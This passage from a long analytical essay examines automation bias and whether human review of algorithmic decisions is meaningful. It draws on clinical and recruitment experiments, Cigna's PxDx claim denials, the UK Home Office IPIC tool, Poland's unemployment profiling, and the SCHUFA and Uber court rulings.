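The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it compared bad advice with good advice. Some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy below the level they reached alone. Both studies used invented cases, and users would probably soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong half the time on real patients.

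Specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, were much harder to sway. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they crossed an important 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 cases give an "automation bias rate" of about 7%, but the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the specialist. The specialists must therefore have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct first estimate.

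Earlier studies found larger effects and the same kinds of error. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight with or without an automated aid. People with the aid made both errors of omission, missing events when it failed to prompt them, and errors of commission, following its wrong instructions even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review cautions that the AI was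 simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic.

### Recruiters who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, got a very different result when it studied professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

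The applicants were members of the public who had already done a test. The "job" applicants had added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and the "loan" applicants had decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended partly on how well one of the people they chose had done.

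One group of professionals decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and showed them how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade. They also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

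Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

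The generic AI still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians, while those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally. So a reviewer can pay very little attention to a biased system and still pass on some of its bias. The professionals had been warned about the discrimination but did not correct for it.

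The Commission's own publicity can lead readers to misread this result. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and later wrote that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from a fair system as from an unfair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both statements fit the data, but a reader who sees only the later one could take it as evidence of rubber-stamping, even though the professionals hardly followed the advice at all.

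The task was also unlike most recruitment. Using a six-line profile to predict who can add quickly is mostly guesswork, and a professional may have no good reason to trust a machine's guess. The researchers also asked participants to state their own preferences before seeing any recommendations, which may have weakened the anchoring effect. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals talked about their real work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. This gives some support to the idea that reviewers feel it is risky to depart from a score their employer has endorsed.

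### Selective adherence and under-use

People may also follow advice when it suits them and ignore it when it doesn't, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. In their first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert.

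Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report this as a lack of automation bias. Their comparison shows that people didn't defer to the algorithm more than to a human adviser, but it doesn't show how much they deferred to either. A hiring manager who trusts a score just as much as a colleague's opinion may still not read the application.

In a second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce the selective pattern. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert.

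Selective adherence is a problem for human oversight because the reviewer appears to exercise judgement. A manager who overrides a third of the scores looks independent in the records, even if she accepts every low score for one group and questions the low scores of another. But selective adherence does not explain the CV-screening results well, because participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues followed severe bias almost equally in either direction, whether or not it matched common stereotypes.

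Doctors sometimes make too little use of a good language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to one. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Access to the model did not make the physicians rubber-stamp its answers. They may have distrusted it or not known how to question it, and the scores cannot distinguish these explanations.

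*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, provides some similar evidence from real consultations. Some specialists received assistance from a chatbot called PreA before seeing a patient. The researchers could distinguish these specialists' clinical notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence of independent thought, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the specialists would have written anyway.

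### Call screeners who spotted wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases, based on the family's administrative records. The tool recommended investigating the highest-risk cases, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

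The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to compare the scores staff had seen with the scores they should have seen. The errors were accidental, and the staff were making real decisions about children.

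Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) says this was partly because they could look up the correct information in the county's data systems. Staff also knew what the caller had told them, which the tool did not use.

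The result has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so staff rarely faced a grossly misleading number. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not assign errors at random as they could have in an experiment. And although staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, they may still have followed many of them. But the study shows that people can use a score in their daily work and still notice when it doesn't fit the case.

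### Why the results differ

The call screeners could check the score against the call they had heard and the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history would look odd. The participants in the CV experiment had four similar candidates and four minutes, and nothing in the CVs contradicted the AI. In recruitment, managers need to read the application to have any information independent of the label.

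Expertise and stakes also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the result and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing tasks that matched their work. When experts doing realistic tasks did show automation bias, it was much weaker.

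This explains a lot, but not everything. The Pakistani physicians deferred even though they were experts on a familiar kind of problem and had training in AI. The experienced radiologists also deferred to wrong suggestions on mammograms. Expertise seems to reduce automation bias without removing it, and it probably helps least when the advice is plausible and the expert can't quickly test it.

Researchers disagree about which tasks are most prone to automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias have mostly involved diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly involved predictions about the future. The 2025 survey suggests instead that prediction makes automation bias worse, because it is harder. Recruitment involves both kinds of task, since a manager has to check facts, such as whether an applicant holds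 a licence, and predict whether she will be good at the job. The manager could plausibly defer too much or too little. Earlier work reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely on a system less after seeing it repeat the same mistake, but a recruitment tool's mistakes mostly stay hidden.

Time pressure is often blamed for this deference, and some earlier studies support that explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists gave up correct judgements about as often with time pressure as without it, but their errors appeared to be larger when they had to hurry. The study had too little data for more than a descriptive comparison.

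Accountability may explain some of the remaining difference. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed found less automation bias when people had to answer to others for their decisions. This seems to conflict with the idea that fear of blame makes reviewers follow the score, but the effect probably depends on what they have to answer for. A manager who must justify every rejection has a reason to read the application. If she has to explain herself only when she disagrees with the tool, she may agree with it to avoid explaining.

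### What reduces deference, and what it costs

Asking people to decide before they see the system's output is one of the better-supported measures. Researchers call it a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think when they might otherwise accept the answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, reviews the research on people and reports that this measure reduces over-reliance. It counters anchoring on the score because reviewers already have a view when they see it, and any disagreement is visible.

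People who give their own estimate first can still defer to a score. The pathologists gave theirs first and abandoned 38 correct judgements. In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after they could use a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. That is encouraging, but it does not show that ranking first helped, because the chatbot could have raised their accuracy without it.

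People also dislike being made to think. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, earlier research found that interventions encouraging people to deliberate reduced over-reliance but got worse ratings from users. An organisation that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore choose the one that makes them defer most.

Requiring a written reason works on a similar principle, but the evidence for it is less direct. Research on deliberation and accountability suggests it should help if the reviewer has to cite something in the application. It will help much less if "not a good fit" is an acceptable answer. Asking for a reason only when the manager disagrees with the score could make matters worse, because agreeing would then be the quickest way to finish.

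Explanations have a disappointing record, although vendors and regulators often recommend them. *Is That Clear?* reports that explanations can make people accept more of a system's advice, whether or not it is correct. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Another group of researchers, writing about their own experiment in The Parliament Magazine, reported that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

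An explanation can help if it makes the output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. Suppose a recruitment tool gives a low score with the explanation "no forklift licence found". The manager can check this against the CV in seconds. If the explanation is "low resilience", she would have to repeat the whole assessment to test it, and the phrase may just make the score sound more convincing. For the same reason, links to sources can be more useful than a fluent justification. *Is That Clear?* describes work in which sources helped users reject a language model's wrong answers, and users relied less on a model that expressed uncertainty in the first person.

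Warnings about particular cases have measurably improved physicians' performance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating derived from three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

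The trial tested the cues together, so the benefit could have come from the general accuracy figure, the warning on each case or both. It is also unclear whether the physicians thought harder or just switched their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light. If they switched, the measure will fail whenever all the models make the same mistake, and a green light could then make a wrong answer more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues fairly describe the approach as scalable, but scaling it may only give more physicians a second automated opinion.

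Training alone looks weak. Twenty hours of it did not stop physicians from following the planted errors in 2025. Wilson and colleagues tried a shorter intervention, in which some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before screening CVs. Selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes for the job rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Rewards may be more promising, since *Is That Clear?* reports that people over-rely less when checking is more worthwhile to them. An employer could reward careful review instead of speed, but would have to accept slower hiring.

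The best-supported measure has the clearest drawback. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified CV, to match the pace of real screening. At that pace, the manager with four hundred applications would need nearly seven hours to judge them all before seeing any scores, and she could no longer use the scores to decide which applications to read first.

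## How workload and screen design reduce review to approval

A manager could probably find seven hours to judge four hundred applications before looking at the scores, but she would not have time to judge ten thousand that way, however careful she was. Even if she knows about automation bias, distrusts the software and wants to read every case, she may still end up approving its output. Her employer decides how many cases she gets, what her screen shows first, how much work it takes to disagree and what happens if she disagrees often.

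### Ten thousand applications in 140 hours

The ICO's illustrative company has 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. The ICO gives neither a reading time nor a staffing level, so this calculation assumes that a recruiter needs five minutes to read an application, look at the assessment results and decide. It also assumes that the company has set aside 140 staff hours, enough for four recruiters to spend a week on the task. Reading every application would take about 833 hours, or roughly 24 weeks of work for one person.

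| How the recruiters work | Staff hours | Time per application | Rejected unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 10,000 properly | 833 | 5 minutes | None |
| Divide the available time equally | 140 | About 50 seconds | None |
| Read only the 1,000 highest scorers | 140 | 8.4 minutes | 9,000 |
| Read the top 1,000 properly and glance at the rest | 140 | 5 minutes, then about 23 seconds | None |

A recruiter has fifty seconds to open the application, read it, compare it with the score and record a decision. They might manage that for a candidate who plainly lacks something essential, but would struggle to do it for a school-leaver with an unusual CV and a middling personality assessment.

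Recruiters who read only the top 1,000 applications reject the other 9,000 people on the score alone, which the ICO would class as automated decision-making. This is still the sensible choice if the aim is to fill 100 places well, because each likely candidate gets more than eight minutes. The recruiters can also truthfully say they read applications with care.

Even if the tool set out each candidate's answers so clearly that a proper review took two minutes instead of five, reviewing everyone would still take 333 hours, more than twice the time the company has.

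The company saves time by leaving applications unread. Compared with spending five minutes on every application, it saves 693 hours by keeping to its 140. With the two-minute layout, it could review every application and still save 500 hours, but it would lose the other 193. That may be worthwhile. But if the company bought the software expecting to save all 693 hours, its staffing plan leaves too little time to read most applications, whatever its policy on human review.

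### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The shortest reviews on record come from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, although the company disputes their reported length. Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check doctors' bills for about 50 tests and treatments, all common and fairly cheap, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in the trade publication Becker's. Software compares the procedure on the bill with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's coverage policy accepts the pairing, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna and can refuse payment on the grounds that the treatment was not medically necessary.

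People at Cigna wrote the list of acceptable pairings in advance, so the medical director's review was the only point before a denial when anyone could consider whether it suited a particular patient.

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

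These numbers and the counts for individual doctors came from internal Cigna documents. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about one working week of review. The article does not explain how Cigna measured the time.

The evidence of what the doctors did in those seconds is less certain because it comes from former employees, most of them anonymous. They told ProPublica that medical directors did not see patient records and signed off on the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds, faster than the average in the documents. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, also said, under his own name, that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the arrangement, saying that it picked out claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one by hand would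 mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna told the reporters that their work was biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a public reply that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software for matching codes, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. It added that PxDx denied nobody care, because the review took place after treatment. That is a fair point about access to treatment, but it doesn't establish who decided not to pay.

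Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches with "only superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna says in the same report that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but doesn't give its own. It says medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

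Cigna's description does not mention the patient's medical records, so the two sides may be closer on the facts than their language suggests. They disagree about how long the doctors looked, and about whether checking a pair of codes against a policy amounts to deciding that a treatment was unnecessary. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

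According to the plaintiffs, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that Cigna could not reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

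The court ruled on what the promise means and did not find that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button. At this stage, as Courthouse News pointed out, a judge considers whether a claim is plausible and does not decide its merits. The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. It also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the first-named plaintiff. It allowed a claim alleging that Cigna breached its duties in running the plans to go ahead, along with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

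By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a wider class, and the trial was then scheduled for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Sworn evidence may eventually establish what the doctors saw and did, which journalists could learn only from former staff.

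ProPublica's report quotes former Cigna executives as saying that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a medical director reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. A company presentation estimated that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim, and Cigna added the test. If an ordinary review cost $200, at the low end of the executives' estimate, reviewing all those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the estimated saving.

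A longer review would not always have been better, though. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. An independent reviewer then decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. His case doesn't show how many other denials were wrong. Successful appeals don't show this either, because few people appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

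### What the screen puts first

Reviewers rarely spread their time evenly, and the order of the list affects which candidates get it. Suppose the four recruiters don't stop at the top 1,000. They start with the highest score and give each application five minutes. Their 140 hours run out after application 1,680, and the 8,320 lower-ranked applications go unread.

If recruiters read the same number of applications in random order instead of score order, a strong candidate with a mistakenly low score would have about a one-in-six chance of reaching a recruiter, rather than no chance.

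Colours have a similar effect, as in the ICO's red, amber and green example, and they also remove information. If the tool marks everyone below 60 as red, a candidate with 59 looks the same as one with 12. A manager with an hour to spare might want to start with the near misses, but she cannot identify them from the colours.

Sorting also skews what recruiters learn about the tool. A recruiter who reads from the top will notice if the tool gives high scores to weak candidates, but not if it gives low scores to strong ones.

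Batch approval reduces review even more than sorting does. According to the former employees, a Cigna doctor could deny 50 claims with one submission. Even if the doctor could open any of them, doing so meant interrupting a ten-second task to look for a problem that nothing on the screen had flagged.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) also orders cases for staff and recommends which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. The Home Office explained how it works in a freedom-of-information dispute that the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) settled. "Business rules" include or exclude records according to set conditions, and managers can narrow the results further. Staff receive the results in order of priority, then accept or reject each recommendation.

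A low place on this list has different consequences from a low place in recruitment. Someone facing enforcement action may be relieved if no caseworker opens the file, while someone who wants the Home Office to resolve their case may wait longer. The Home Office stresses that IPIC recommends only which case to work on, not whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. That is a narrower role than deciding the case, but in its hospital example the ICO counts the order in which patients receive treatment as a decision about them.

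### One click to agree, an explanation to disagree

Many systems require reviewers to give a reason only when they depart from the recommendation. These reasons are useful because a rejected recommendation may reveal a faulty rule, and the people who maintain the software need to know what went wrong. But writing them leaves reviewers less time for other work.

Suppose the recruiters can agree with a score in one click but must spend three minutes writing a justification each time they disagree (again, an assumed figure). If they overrode one score in ten, the writing would take 50 of their 140 hours. They would have 90 hours left to read 10,000 applications, or 32 seconds each instead of 50. Overriding more scores would leave them even less time to find the others they should override.

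Privacy International, which campaigns on surveillance and data use, says that IPIC has this imbalance. The group obtained some of the Home Office's internal documents after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials have to give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

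If the description is right, the design makes it easier to accept recommendations, but this doesn't show that officials accept them without thinking. Privacy International asks what would stop overworked officials from rubber-stamping recommendations, but it gives no acceptance rate, no record of how long officials spend on each one, and no example of an official approving one unread.

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations and that a person reviews every one that leads to a decision affecting a migrant. It said it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is inappropriate and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in a separate casework system. The Home Office checks a random sample of data from the rules once a year.

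An employer can encourage staff to reject bad recommendations and still make rejection more work, so none of this contradicts the claim about explanations. But the separate casework system weakens the campaigners' argument. If an official has to enter the action there, accepting takes more than one click, and the difference in effort may be smaller than it appears. The extra step also gives the official another chance to notice that something is wrong.

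The ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, and the ICO ruled that it could. The ICO cited the user guides in support of the Home Office's account. A user guide can show that officials are able to reject a recommendation, but not how often they seriously consider it.

The two sides also disagree about which decisions the tool is used for. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations on EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office says it does not use IPIC to decide bail conditions or removals, and the ICO did not agree with the complainant that the training guide indicated a wider use. Both accounts could be partly true if the tool recommends that an official review someone's bail conditions without recommending what they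 should be.

*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes Privacy International's complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. In its announcement, the group worded its central allegation cautiously, saying that migrants "appear to be" subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. Because this complaint concerns data protection law, it raises the question of human review more directly than the earlier dispute over documents.

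### When disagreeing counts against the reviewer

An employer can discourage careful review through workload targets alone. Suppose recruiters have a target of one application every 50 seconds. A recruiter who spends five minutes on a doubtful case falls five applications behind. She can catch up only by spending less time on other applicants, and the quickest way to do that is to agree with the software's score.

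According to ProPublica's account of Cigna's records, each medical director received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The records do not establish that Cigna penalised slow doctors or rewarded fast ones, and ProPublica does not describe any penalty for disagreeing with the software. Still, a doctor who receives a monthly count of cases cleared, but no count of mistakes caught, can reasonably infer that clearing cases matters more to the company.

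Limiting how often reviewers can disagree would put more direct pressure on them to approve. An employer might, for example, question anyone who overrides more than 5% of scores. The Home Office says it has no targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC recommendations, but its statement does not cover targets for how many cases an official must complete. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets" and backlogs but does not document them.

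Reviewers may also hesitate to overrule the system, even without a target, if they believe their employer trusts the system more than it trusts them. The bankers and recruiters the Joint Research Centre interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. Poland's job centres put their clerks in a similar position.

GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, describes a system that Polish job centres used to score unemployed people between 2014 and 2019. A clerk entered a person's demographic information and then interviewed them at the computer. The system gave each entry a score from 0 to 8 and used the total to place the person in one of three profiles, which determined the forms of assistance they could apply for. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the tool, notes that job centres used it on every unemployed person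 in the country.

The clerk had an advantage over a hiring manager looking at a dashboard because she had met the person, but the form limited how she could use what she knew. The Berlin research institute HIIG explains that the interview questions sounded open but accepted only fixed answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. If someone's real obstacle was a combination of two, or was not on the list, the clerk could understand it and still have no way to make it count towards the score.

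According to HIIG, 2% of unemployed people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system, that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* recounts that policy-makers promoted the tool by calling its results "objective" and the judgement of frontline officials "subjective". They had some reason to, because critics had complained that the earlier arrangements left room for arbitrary decisions and led to different treatment in different parts of the country. Job centres could also concentrate on the people who were easiest to help. But the tool could not limit officials' discretion if they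 regularly overruled it, since each changed profile would bring back the personal judgement that the tool was meant to remove.

Critics say that clerks in Poland rarely changed the category that the computer produced. That would fit this kind of pressure, but it would not prove rubber-stamping, because a count of changes cannot show whether clerks agreed with the category, lacked the time to argue, or expected trouble if they changed it.

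The job centres' opinion of the system makes it less likely that clerks simply agreed with its results. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. These answers came from offices, so they do not show how individual clerks handled cases. But they suggest that many offices kept using a system they did not believe in, which automation bias cannot explain.

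Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court. The main objection was that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The clerks' role was not central to the challenge either.

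## When a score settles the outcome before a person acts

Polish job centres calculated their own scores, but banks often buy credit scores from another company. The scoring company may say that it only supplies information, and the bank may say that its own staff decide. A rejected applicant needs to know which of them made the decision, because the rules on automated decisions, including the right to an explanation, apply to whoever made it.

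European courts have approached this in two ways. The first is to measure how strongly the outcome depends on the score. If the dependence is strong enough, the company that produced the score has already made a decision, whatever the bank does next. The second is to establish whether the person who formally decides had any real influence.

### A credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely a person is to pay. It places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong.

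SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions about contracts. OQ complained to the data protection regulator in the state of Hesse, which found no breach. She then took the regulator to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

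In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party, such as a lender, draws strongly on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

The CJEU considered the article's three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The requirement that the decision be based solely on automated processing was easily met, because the CJEU applied it to the scoring rather than the loan, and everyone agreed that the scoring was profiling. The CJEU considered the lender's behaviour only when assessing whether the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost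 all cases when the applicant's score was too low, and the CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" affects the applicant significantly.

On this reasoning, SCHUFA's scoring can still fall under Article 22 even if the bank's loan officer is conscientious. Her work would help SCHUFA avoid the article only if it made the bank's refusals depend less on the score.

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and warned that companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the process between them.

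Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling, because Article 22 has exceptions, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law met the conditions for one. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that the duty to comply now falls on the credit reference agency as well as the lender. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, adds that the CJEU settled an old argument by treating the article as a prohibition rather than merely a right that people have to invoke.

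The Court of Justice did not define "strongly". It accepted "almost all cases" as enough but set no minimum, and it took that finding from the Wiesbaden court without testing it.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the other end of the process eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts and told them they had committed fraud. They could no longer work through the app and lost significant income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case by a labour-market research organisation. The drivers asked Uber for information about the decisions. They were entitled to an explanation of the logic only if Uber had made the decisions automatically.

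Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that one or more members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand.

WageIndicator reports that the court held Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block.

The judges found that Uber had failed to prove that staff in Kraków did more than approve every fraud signal without thinking. They did not find that the staff actually worked this way, which would have been harder to establish. The staff may have investigated some cases carefully, but Uber could not rely on their work without examples, figures or a record of what they did.

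The court found that Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests for information, but it had too little evidence to find the same for a fourth. Accounts of its ruling on trade secrets differ slightly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in an EU agency's database, says companies cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's comment on the case, says more narrowly that Uber had not argued that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate to protect its secrets. On that account, a company might still be able to withhold some details.

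Uber did not comply with the court's order in time. In October 2023 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, and €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The case concerned access to information, so it did not settle whether the drivers had committed fraud.

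On the same day in April, the appeal court ruled on two related cases in which drivers asked about earlier steps in the process. According to WageIndicator's summary, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way the company allocated journeys. In the other case, drivers working in the UK, whom WageIndicator identifies as members of the drivers' union ADCU, asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR) says in *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings* that the court recognised the drivers' right to meaningful information about the logic of systems for matching, fraud detection and pricing.

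Uber and Ola ran these systems themselves and acted on the results, so the drivers knew which company to ask, unlike OQ, whose lender and scoring company each referred to the other.

### The Austrian employment service

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, also produced and used its own score. From 2016 it developed a system called AMAS to estimate a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The system used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health, caring responsibilities, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case. It did not use motivation, debts, addiction or housing. It placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

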